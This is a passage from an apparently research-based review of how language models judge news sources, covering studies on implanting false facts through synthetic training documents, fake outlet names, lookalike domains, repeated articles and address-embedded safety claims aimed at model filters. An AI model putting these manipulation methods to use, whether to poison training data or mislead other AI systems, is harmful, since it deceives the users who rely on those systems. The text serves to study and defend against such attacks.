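| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as org | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
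| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Gao and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a tenth of a point can't be distinguished from chance. But random strings worked as well as readable addresses, which suggests that addresses help by showing which pages belong together and that the model doesn't need to interpret them.

A readable address can still influence the finished model. Gao and colleagues put different addresses before test questions. The MeCo model correctly answered 60.9 percent of one set of common-sense questions when they followed the address of a trivia site, but 53.6 percent when they followed that of the message board 4chan. Making up an address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the model's average score by half a point, compared with a tenth of a point for a model trained without addresses.

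The model is unlikely to have seen the made-up addresses in training, so it was presumably responding to the words in them. A lookalike domain such as spiegel.ltd could benefit in the same way, since it contains the name of a respected magazine. Replacing addresses with random strings before training might prevent this, because spiegel.ltd and spiegel.de would get unrelated strings, and the strings did not lower test scores in this experiment. Gao and colleagues did not test this as a defence, and their test questions were not about false news.

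Later studies found both benefits and drawbacks to such labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) confirms that detailed labels speed up training, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. Giving a model both a web address and a detailed quality score, a possible way to teach it which sites to trust, left it no better in the end than a model trained without labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short excerpt.

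### Whether training data keep the address

Most public collections of training text come from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and many record each page's address, according to Gao and colleagues. A developer can use these addresses to exclude a site such as washingtonpost.pm before training. In standard training the model receives only the text, so if the developer doesn't exclude the site, the model gets the false article with the real journalist's byline but without the address that would have shown the article was fake.

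Standard training thus removes a page's web address, the sign of credibility that is hardest to fake, and keeps the easiest ones, such as the masthead and byline. A publisher can write any masthead or byline it likes, but the crawler records the address from which it downloaded the page. An impostor could use an address similar to a newspaper's, but to get the newspaper's own label in a MeCo-style system, it would have to break into the newspaper's site.

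Even with addresses, a model might see only a few dozen pages from a small site, which is little evidence of whether the site is reliable. In the collection that Gao and colleagues mainly used, 2 percent of the sites, each with more than about 100 pages, supplied 65 percent of the text. The other 35 percent came from a very large number of smaller sites.

### Would a forged label work?

If a label changes how much a model learns from a text, it is reasonable to guess that a forged label could too, but no published experiment appears to have tested forged news labels in training. The experiments with tags also suggest a method that needs no forgery. If most of the reworded press articles on one of Dougan's sites are accurate, the site could build a good record of its own, and its planted stories would then correspond to the false 5 percent in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' variation.

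In the closest realistic test, however, signs of credibility made little difference to whether a model believed false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and trained the model on them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then rewrote the documents so that one version attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, another attributed them to plausible fictional ones, and a third removed the names and other signs of credibility. The model came to believe the false facts about equally with all three versions.

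The model did believe a false fact more when the documents stated it clearly and agreed with one another. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not be the reason. An older study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), found that false information misled models more when it was written like a news report or research paper than like a tweet or blog post. The study varied the writing style but not the name of an outlet.

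These results suggest that a propagandist would influence training more by publishing many consistent articles than by borrowing a famous name. False beliefs typically appeared in Slocum and colleagues' model after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day, but they cover many subjects and would make up a tiny part of a commercial model's training text, whereas the implanted documents made up half of the text in this experiment.

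The question is not settled. Training on 40,000 documents that all agreed may have taught the model the false facts so thoroughly that a famous name made little difference. A name might matter more with 50 documents, or when other articles contradict the claim. Slocum and colleagues also changed people and institutions throughout the documents, and did not test the outlet's name or web address separately.

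A direct test would train copies of one model on the same false stories and change only the label: a real newspaper's address, a lookalike domain, an unknown local paper or no label. It would also have to vary the number of stories and include articles from other outlets that contradict the stories. Small open models would be enough for a first attempt. The cost should be modest, since Slocum and colleagues paid only about 80 dollars to generate the documents for each false fact.

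## Experiments that change only the named source

The audits could not show whether chatbots cited fake newspapers because of their names, search ranking or relevance to the question. In a controlled experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of the name by keeping a text the same, changing only the source attached to it, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the named source of 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Four models evaluated the statements very similarly when no author was named. When the researchers attributed the same statements to Chinese people, agreement scores fell for all four models, especially the one made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

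In these experiments, the source is just a few words in the prompt, and the model gets no proof that the attribution is true. This makes them useful for studying impersonation, since an impostor also uses a publisher's name without being that publisher. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models give a piece of evidence different weight depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing authenticates that origin.

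### How to measure source preference

Schuster, Gautam and Markert, who created the newspaper names described earlier, tested models on facts they could not already know. The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in a single detail. For example, one table lists Sarah Kim's birth date as October 15, 1986, and the other lists it as August 14, 1987. The model has to choose between the two dates.

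Each table can have one of four types of source: a government agency ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper ("Arvenholm Examiner"), a private person ("Matthew Chen") or a social media user ("@GrantedMortal7505"). All the sources are invented, so no model could have been trained on their track records. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They did not count written answers. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, A or B, and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1. They then compared the probabilities with and without sources:

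source preference = *P*(A, with sources) − *P*(A, without sources)

A positive number means A's source helped A more than B's source helped B. Models often favour whichever table comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

In an example with invented numbers, one table attributed to the Arvenholm Examiner gives Sarah Kim's birth year as 1986, and another attributed to a social media user gives it as 1987. Without the sources, the model gives 1986 a probability of 0.60 when its table comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. With the sources, these probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.65. The increases are 0.15 and 0.25, so the model's source preference is their average, 0.20, in the newspaper's favour.

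A preference of 20 points can leave a model's answer unchanged. If a name raises an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the model still favors the other answer. If the probability starts at 0.45, a much smaller shift would change which answer the model favors. The measure is good for detecting whether a name has any influence, but it doesn't measure how often a user would get a different answer.

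### Newspapers before individuals

All 13 models favoured information with a source over information marked "No source available", even when the source was an unknown person. When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government most, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the answer letters with numbers.

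The Arvenholm Examiner is an invented newspaper, yet its name alone gave it an advantage over a named person. Another invented outlet, such as the Alaska Navigator, could get the same advantage on its first day. The experiment does not show how an invented newspaper would fare against a real one, which it would often compete with on the web.

The researchers also gave one newspaper a low circulation figure (100 to 5,000) and the other a high one (25,000 to 600,000), and all the models tended to favour the larger paper. To check that the models weren't just responding to big numbers, the researchers labelled the same figures "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or thing in question. Someone creating a fake local paper could exploit both preferences by claiming a suitable town and a high circulation.

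Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour, but stronger. In 38, the stated preference was significant in the opposite direction.

Some evidence suggests that having a source matters more than which source it is. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Both kinds of citation raised the models' error rates, and fabricated citations attached to true claims raised them most, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The claims covered science, law, medicine and general knowledge, so the result may not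 apply to rival news reports, but it is a reason not to assume that a famous name always influences a model more than an obscure one.

### Repeating a claim

A source that models prefer less can overcome that disadvantage by repeating its claim. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the type of source models had preferred most, against social media users, the type they had preferred least, and gave the users' version extra support in three ways.

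- Two different users each had their own copy of the same table. All the models switched to the users' answer, and the average shift was 33.9 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. The models again switched, with an average shift of 30.0 points, although nobody new had confirmed anything.
- A single table named two users as its sources. The average shift was only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.

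The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. This matters for operations like Storm-1516, which publish the same story on many sites.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let "simple repetition" influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model fully returned to its original ranking of sources.

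Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and left one unchanged as a "teacher". They trained the other, the "student", to give the same probabilities for a conflict with a repeated table as the teacher gave for that conflict without the repetition. The student minimised

0.2 × *D*(no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences in place, and the second removes the influence of repetition.

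The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points, or by 79.2 percent, when a government source was set against repeated text without a source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The training data included only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the effect extended to other types of source. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

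But this result comes from one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers point out that deleting the duplicate table would also have worked. The training also preserves whatever preference the model started with, so if the model gave a cloned site extra weight because of a newspaper's name, it would still do so after training.

### Reprints, rewrites and famous agencies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested repetition without a competing answer in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as reports from news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without any reports, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share the models accepted with reports.

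| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one invented outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

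The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation, but both accepted fewer claims after ten identical reports than after three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report from an outlet that didn't exist, so reprints could add little.

Llama 3.2 accepted 71 percent of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when they came from one. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues, who also tested a Llama 3.2 model and found that one user repeating a claim worked almost as well as two users making it. The difference may come from the task. Schuster's models had to pick one of two answers, so repetition could affect which one they chose, while Metales and colleagues' models could reject the claim. When models can reject a claim, a network of differently named sites has an advantage over one site that repeats itself.

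Naming famous outlets did not make the models more likely to accept claims. When the identical reports came from Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims than when they came from unknown outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival outlets may look suspicious. When the three reports were worded differently, the famous names changed almost nothing. Three of the four models already accepted at least 97 percent of such claims from unknown outlets, so their rates could hardly rise. Llama 3.2, the only model with room for an increase, stayed at 34 percent.

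Telling a model that the reports have one origin does not reliably fix the problem either. With this note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so the note acted as a general warning. It mostly had no effect on the smaller models.

A better approach may be to remove the copies before the model sees them. This has to be automatic because copying is also normal in honest journalism. In a sample of 200,000 real news articles, 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. Software that compares wording finds ordinary reprints, but it missed all 200 articles that Metales and colleagues had an AI model rewrite. They added a test of whether the later article contained new names, numbers or other specifics. They then used both methods to group copies among real articles with inserted claims, and gave phi4 only one article from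 each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67 percent to 9 percent for reprints, 14 percent for rewrites, and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

This is promising against networks of AI-reworded articles like Dougan's, but it would not help against outlets that agree on a false story and each write it up separately.

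### Real outlets' names on other outlets' stories

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used real outlets to measure the effect of a real reputation, which invented newspapers can't show. They tested 12 models from six companies. They had ChatGPT write pairs of short news stories with equivalent content, labelled the two stories in each pair with different outlets, and asked each model which it would publish based on journalistic standards. An outlet's score was the percentage of its comparisons in which the model chose the story with its label. A model that ignored the labels would give every outlet a score of about 50 percent.

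The named outlet affected most models' responses. Larger models generally had stronger preferences among outlets. For example, scores from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters varied nearly three times as much across outlets of different political leanings as scores from one with 1.5 billion. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets similarly.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model received three articles, one from each side, and chose the best. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles.

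Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared above right-leaning articles. So part of the apparent preference for left-leaning content is a preference for certain publishers.

The researchers designed the swaps to study political bias, but the swaps also come close to a test of impersonation. Each swapped label put a real outlet's name on an article the outlet had never published, and the model judged the article more or less favorably as a result. Operators of cloned sites rely on the same effect. However, a cloned site's address might reveal that it is fake, while these models had only the outlet's name to identify the source.

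The researchers also told the models to disregard the outlets' names and decide based only on the quality of the article. The added instruction began, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". The instruction barely reduced the skew and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that choose products. Telling five models that a shop's web address had "no relation whatsoever" to the price of its products changed the rate at which they chose the favoured shop by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Telling them instead that the less favoured shop was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points. An instruction that makes a specific claim about a source may therefore work better than one that says the source is irrelevant.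 For a news chatbot, the instruction would have to name the suspect site, so somebody would need to have identified it first.

### When an address inherits a brand's standing

Khan and colleagues repeated the labelling test with each outlet's web address or social media handle in place of its name, such as nytimes.com or @nytimes instead of "The New York Times". Many models ranked the outlets in much the same order whichever form the test used. The models had evidently connected the different forms with the same brand, most reliably when the address or handle looked like the brand's name.

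One exception was GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. It preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given the outlet's name, but in 53 percent when given the handle @apfactcheck and 51 percent when given x.com/apfactcheck. The last two figures are about what an outlet with no reputation would get. Using the organisation's own web address did not cause the same drop.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little of the handle in training, or that the way models split text into pieces hid its connection to the outlet. A model might also have reason to trust a social media account less than a published article. But general distrust of X accounts can't be the whole explanation, because many other outlets kept their standing when the researchers used their handles.

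Models can thus fail to credit a genuine account with its owner's reputation because the account doesn't look enough like the owner's name. More worryingly, they could extend that reputation to a fake address that resembles the name. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these associations by creating deceptive identities that impersonate brands and mislead AI agents. By this reasoning, a lookalike domain such as spiegel.ltd could gain much of Der Spiegel's credibility.

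This is still an inference, because the experiment used only genuine names, addresses and handles. A model that connects nytimes.com with The New York Times may have learned that exact address, in which case it might give a slightly different one no credit. It may instead be matching similar words more loosely, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the outlets' names with credentials such as follower counts and age. The results were less consistent than those for circulation, as some models favoured outlets with more followers and others those with fewer. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although the two give the same information. Someone who invents credentials for a fake newspaper therefore can't be sure which will help.

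### Relevance and signs of rigour

An older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), seems at first to contradict these findings. It gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two passages from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". A passage's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. The study tested GPT-4, an early Claude and three open models, all now several generations old.

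The researchers then edited the passages by adding scientific references, making the tone more objective or more confident, or appending the name and phone number of a made-up author. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the signs of rigour and authorship made little difference or lowered the win rate.

Edits that made a passage more relevant to the question worked much better. One of the most effective simply added a line at the top stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself. Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied heavily on relevance and largely ignored qualities people look for in a trustworthy text.

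This is compatible with a strong effect of outlet identity, because the models in this study usually didn't know which outlet they were reading. Wan and colleagues withheld each page's web address, date and headings, though an outlet's name sometimes remained in the passage. Schuster and Khan showed the source and, in their controlled tests, made the competing texts equally relevant. Each study held constant what the others varied, so a model can ignore a footnote in an article and still respond to the newspaper's name above it.

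A fake local newspaper such as the Kalamazoo Beacon can benefit both from how closely its articles match voters' questions and from publishing them under a newspaper's name.

None of these experiments measured how much less relevant a news article can be and still be chosen because of its outlet's name. Song and colleagues have measured something close to this for shopping, hotel bookings and academic papers. They compared pairs of search results in which one met all the same requirements as the other plus one more, counting only cases where the AI agent chose just one of the two. When the agent was neutral towards both sources, it typically chose the worse result 19 percent of the time. This rose to 68 percent when the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, and fell to 2 percent when the sources were reversed. If news works similarly, agents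 could often choose an article from a favoured outlet over one that answers the question slightly better.

### What forced choices leave out

Most of these experiments make a model choose between two short texts. A chatbot has other options, such as saying that it doesn't know. Schuster and colleagues tested this option by adding the answer "Can't be answered". Most models still gave most of their probability to one of the two conflicting answers, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

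Gemini 2.5 Pro changed much more. In Metales and colleagues' test, it accepted 64 percent of false claims after one report when it had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11 percent and was unsure about the rest. After three differently worded reports, it accepted all of them even when "unsure" was an option. A forced choice can therefore exaggerate how readily a model believes a single fake news report, but probably not several.

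A chatbot can also tell the user that the sources disagree, for example that a government registry gives one date and a newspaper another. Multiple-choice tests don't allow this. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses written answers instead, partly because they are closer to normal use and partly because a model may recognise a multiple-choice question as a test and behave differently.

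Comparing two texts side by side is also unlike choosing from a page of search results. In Song and colleagues' study, agents ran their own searches, received up to ten results at a time, and could choose several or search again. All 12 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, favoured some sources and avoided others. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so the other studies' results shouldn't be dismissed because of the age of their models.

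Names had less effect in these longer lists. Revealing the sources widened the gap between favoured and disfavoured ones by about 12 percentage points on average. When the agents saw only two results, with the sources swapped between them, the average difference was about 21 points. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a forced choice between two texts seems to overstate how much a name matters in ordinary searching. In nine of the 11 models with results for this comparison, showing the web address alone produced more than four-fifths of the widening, and adding the source's name to the text made little further difference.

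Experiments with fictional facts leave out the effect of what a model already knows. After three copies, phi4 accepted 90 percent of Metales and colleagues' false claims about invented people, but 24 percent of those that contradicted well-known facts. Stories from fake newspapers are often about people or events that nobody else has reported on, so the results for fictional facts may apply better to them than to most news. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models with sources of increasing authority, up to the World Health Organization. A more authoritative source moved all four slightly towards clearly false claims, but away from claims phrased in absolute terms.

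Finally, the models in the two-text tests could not look anything up, so they could not check whether the Arvenholm Examiner existed or whether a newspaper had really published the article under its name. Giving them more options or letting them write an answer would not have changed this. A chatbot with search could look for the article on the newspaper's own site, but experiments without search can't show how often it would.

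## Experiments on web addresses, logos and bylines

The experiments on named sources usually gave models the source as a line of text. A cloned site also copies a newspaper's logo, layout and bylines, and often most of its address. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Chih-Ting Liao and Xin Cao used screenshots of news articles to test these cues separately. Security researchers have run much larger tests of web addresses, but their fake addresses mostly imitate technology companies.

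### The same article under eight outlets' names

Liao and Cao made web pages that showed six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, under the names of eight outlets. They classed four outlets as more credible (The New York Times, Reuters, The Guardian and the BBC) and four as less credible (the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, The Sun and the National Enquirer). They showed screenshots of the pages to vision-language models, which process images as well as text, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?"

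The researchers subtracted the model's internal score for "No" from its score for "Yes" to get the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". At zero, the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It gave +6.32 (odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour of "Yes") when the page carried the name of The New York Times and −4.59 (almost 100 to 1 against) when it carried the National Enquirer's.

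The model's ratings put the eight outlets in an order close to Media Bias/Fact Check's, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The model made some mistakes, such as rating the Daily Mail mildly credible when the rating site puts it in its low tier.

Logos also affected the model's scores. When the pages showed only the outlets' logos, the scores spanned 7.08 points, compared with 10.91 for names in plain lettering. The BBC scored higher with its logo than with its name, and the National Enquirer's logo lowered its score much less than its name did. Many news logos, including the BBC's, consist of letters, so the model may partly have been reading them. Either way, an impostor that copies an outlet's logo gains much of the outlet's credibility with a model that sees the page.

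The design probably makes the effect look larger than it is, because the more credible outlets always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid layout. Without any masthead, these layouts differed by about one point. But the names clearly had an effect of their own, since the Daily Mail scored six points above the National Enquirer in the same tabloid layout.

The question also asked about the source, so a model that answered from the outlet's name was partly following the instructions. When the researchers worded the question in four other ways, the effect shrank a lot but did not disappear, with scores spanning 3.3 to 4.6 points.

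### Weighing the outlet against the evidence

To find out how the outlet compares with the article itself, Liao and Cao made two versions of each article with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version attributed its claims to named people and public records. The poorly sourced one relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The model's average scores were:

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
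|---|---|---|
| More credible outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less credible outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The average answer was "Yes" for articles under a respected name and "No" for those under a less respected name, regardless of how well the articles were sourced.

The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to the score:

score = *b*₀ + *b*(cue) × cue + *b*(evidence) × evidence

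They call the ratio of the two weights, ignoring their signs, the *Source-Override Index*:

index = |*b*(cue)| ÷ |*b*(evidence)|

The weights were 2.92 for the outlet's name and 1.62 for sourcing, which gives an index of about 1.8. Liao and Cao report 1.79, from unrounded weights. In the table, changing from a less credible to a more credible outlet raises the score by 5.83 points on average, and changing from poor to good sourcing raises it by 3.25, which also gives a ratio of 1.79.

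An index above 1 means that the cue affected the model's judgement more than the evidence did. However, the index depends on how different the researchers made the two versions. If the poor version had contained an obvious falsehood, the evidence would probably have counted for more and the index would have been lower. A model with an index above 1 is also not necessarily making a mistake, provided that the newspaper really published the article.

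The model readily detected the difference in sourcing. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the evidence had a weight of 4.71 and the outlet had almost none (−0.13). Liao and Cao conclude that the model can assess sourcing but relies on the outlet instead when asked about credibility. This is broadly right, although the sourcing still changed the model's credibility score by more than three points.

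### Which cues outweighed the evidence

Liao and Cao calculated the index for five cues in seven models. They used a generic masthead for the last four cues so that no outlet's name could influence the result. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Outlet name | Web address | Layout | Byline | Quoted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
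| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, and the address did so in four. To test the address, the researchers drew a browser bar above the page that read either nytimes.com or infowars.com, a notorious American conspiracy site. These two sites contrast more sharply than the eight newspapers do, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. The address mattered more in the larger InternVL models but less in the larger Qwen model, so it is too early to say that bigger models rely more on addresses.

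Quoting a named expert instead of an anonymous "person familiar with the matter" made hardly any difference. The effect of layout, tested with a broadsheet page and something like a post on X, exceeded 1 only in InternVL3-2B, where it wasn't statistically significant. Doppelganger's careful copies of newspaper layouts may therefore have little extra influence on a model that already sees the newspaper's name.

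Layout may matter more when a model has to decide whether a document is genuine. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) finds that models are unreliable at judging AI-generated images, such as forged notices and news screenshots, that contain several signs of credibility. In one example, a model classified a fake notice about a postponed exam as real because its typography, layout and paper texture were consistent. Human annotators also struggled, and by majority vote they caught 63 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 27 percent of the real images.

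### What the byline test leaves out

The byline test in *Brand-as-Memory* was too narrow to show that false bylines don't influence models, although the byline column seems to suggest this. According to the paper's appendix, the two bylines were "By Bob Woodward" and "By a contributor". Woodward is the Washington Post reporter famous for Watergate, but the articles were about subjects he isn't known for, such as batteries and coral, and nothing on the page connected him with the Post.

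The impostor site washingtonpost.pm copied the Post's site and put a real Post journalist's name on its articles, so the byline and the masthead each made the other more believable. Liao and Cao did not test that combination or compare real reporters' names with invented ones.

Other experiments suggest that a person's name usually has less influence than an institution's. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, models ranked named individuals below newspapers, and adding an academic title to the name helped only slightly. But these individuals were all invented, so the experiment can't show what a well-known reporter's reputation would add.

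Author labels affect models that grade other people's writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites a finding by Marioriyad and colleagues that models preferred texts labelled as written by an expert to those labelled as written by a human, and preferred both to texts labelled as written by an AI or an unknown author. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) cites a study by Rospocher in which authors' publication records and institutions influenced such models. It also cites an experiment in which human referees rated a paper as more novel and relevant when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. A chatbot looking for a fact may pay less attention to who wrote an article than a model asked to assess its quality.

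A chatbot that looked up a stolen byline, such as Victor Cousin's, might also trust the false story more because he is a real journalist. A single screenshot can't reveal this effect, so researchers would have to let the model search to measure it.

A false article can also be persuasive without a known byline. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave recent models invented news reports that named no real journalist or outlet and asked them to forecast events. When a model's original forecast disagreed with the report, reading the report reversed the forecast in 74 to 82 percent of cases. The models couldn't reliably tell fabricated reports from genuine ones. When asked about one passage at a time, they labelled 98 percent of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones.

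### Where the judgement forms inside a model

Liao and Cao also looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out how an outlet's name affects its answer. The model processes a screenshot and a question in 28 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every small piece of the input. The model produces its answer from the list at the last position, which the researchers studied with three methods.

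The first method, *probing*, tests whether a model's internal values contain particular information. The researchers fitted a simple formula to seven outlets, predicting each one's credibility score from the values after a given layer, and checked it on the eighth. It worked best after layer 19, where it accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the scores. A cruder formula that only sorted the outlets into two groups made no errors even after layer 1. But formulas of that kind could also be fitted fairly well to arbitrary labels, so it was probably only telling the outlets' names apart.

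Probing can't show whether the model uses the information. For that, Liao and Cao used *activation patching*:

1. They showed the model an article under the Daily Mail's name and saved the numbers at the last position after one layer.
2. They showed it the same article in the same layout, but under the National Enquirer's name.
3. At the same layer, they replaced the new numbers with the saved ones and let the model finish.

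A transfer of 0 means the score did not change, and a transfer of 1 means it became the Daily Mail's score. The transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. It has to reach 1 at the last layer, where the model has nothing left to compute, so the useful finding is how suddenly it rises. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, the rise also came about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

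The researchers found that the outlet's reputation begins to affect the answer at layer 19. The model may recognise the newspaper much earlier, at the positions that represent the masthead, which the researchers did not alter.

Repeating the procedure with well-sourced and poorly sourced articles produced almost the same transfer at these layers as for outlets. The model therefore seems to combine the outlet and the evidence into a single judgement, and the outlet usually outweighs the evidence because it changes the numbers more.

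The third method, *steering*, changes the numbers deliberately. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the numbers after layer 20 into simpler patterns, and found one that was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. When they added this pattern while the model read articles under the four respected names, the gap between the two groups of outlets fell by 41 percent, from 5.79 to 3.44 points. The model kept three-quarters of its sensitivity to sourcing. Adding the pattern also affected outlets that the researchers hadn't used to find it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, though less strongly.

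Together, patching and steering are good evidence that these numbers cause the model's answer. Neither method is an obvious defence against impersonation, and Liao and Cao don't present either as one. Steering makes the model trust a respected name less wherever it appears, so it would reduce trust in the real Guardian as much as in an imitation.

### Telling the model to ignore the outlet

Liao and Cao found that telling the model to weigh only the evidence in an article and ignore its outlet worked better than steering. The instruction cut the gap between the two groups of outlets by 89 percent, from 5.79 to 0.65 points, and the index from 1.79 to 0.05. It also made the model more than twice as sensitive to sourcing.

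Khan and colleagues gave their models nearly the same instruction when asking them to choose between real news articles, but it barely helped. The wording can't explain much of the difference in results, because both instructions told the model to disregard the outlet and judge the article.

The articles are a more likely explanation. Liao and Cao's two versions differed clearly in their sourcing, so a model that ignored the outlet could still compare their sources. Khan and colleagues' models had to choose among three professional articles about the same event, and there may have been no obvious best one.

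The shopping experiment by Song and colleagues supports the explanation that models rely on a source's reputation partly to fill in missing information. Its product descriptions left out the price, and telling models that a shop's address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models chose the favoured shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often.

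The two news studies also measured different things. Khan and colleagues measured political skew, some of which could come from the articles themselves even if a model ignored every outlet's name. They tested 12 models, while the 89 percent figure comes from a single model. Giving the same models the same instruction with both kinds of article would show which difference matters most.

The instruction has drawbacks even when it works. The average score of poorly sourced articles under respected names fell from +1.58 to −6.67, so the model would probably also reject a genuine New York Times investigation that relied on anonymous sources. It could also trust a careful fake, because an impostor who writes the article can invent a named expert or a public record as easily as borrow a newspaper's name.

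### Safety claims inside a web address

The screenshot study tested whether models know the reputations of two well-known addresses. Chiba and colleagues tested whether models can detect lookalike domains, which differ slightly from the real address. They used 64 brands, mainly technology and software companies. They also examined whether an impostor can change the result by writing a claim into the address, for example that the site is safe or that the brand has approved it.

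For each brand, the researchers made up a misspelled address and added a short claim, either in the registrable domain or in front of it as a subdomain. They asked five models to act as a security filter and decide whether to raise an alert for each address, seen one at a time. The models saw no web page or ownership record. The researchers treated every misspelled address as an unauthorised imitation, so a good filter would raise an alert for all of them.

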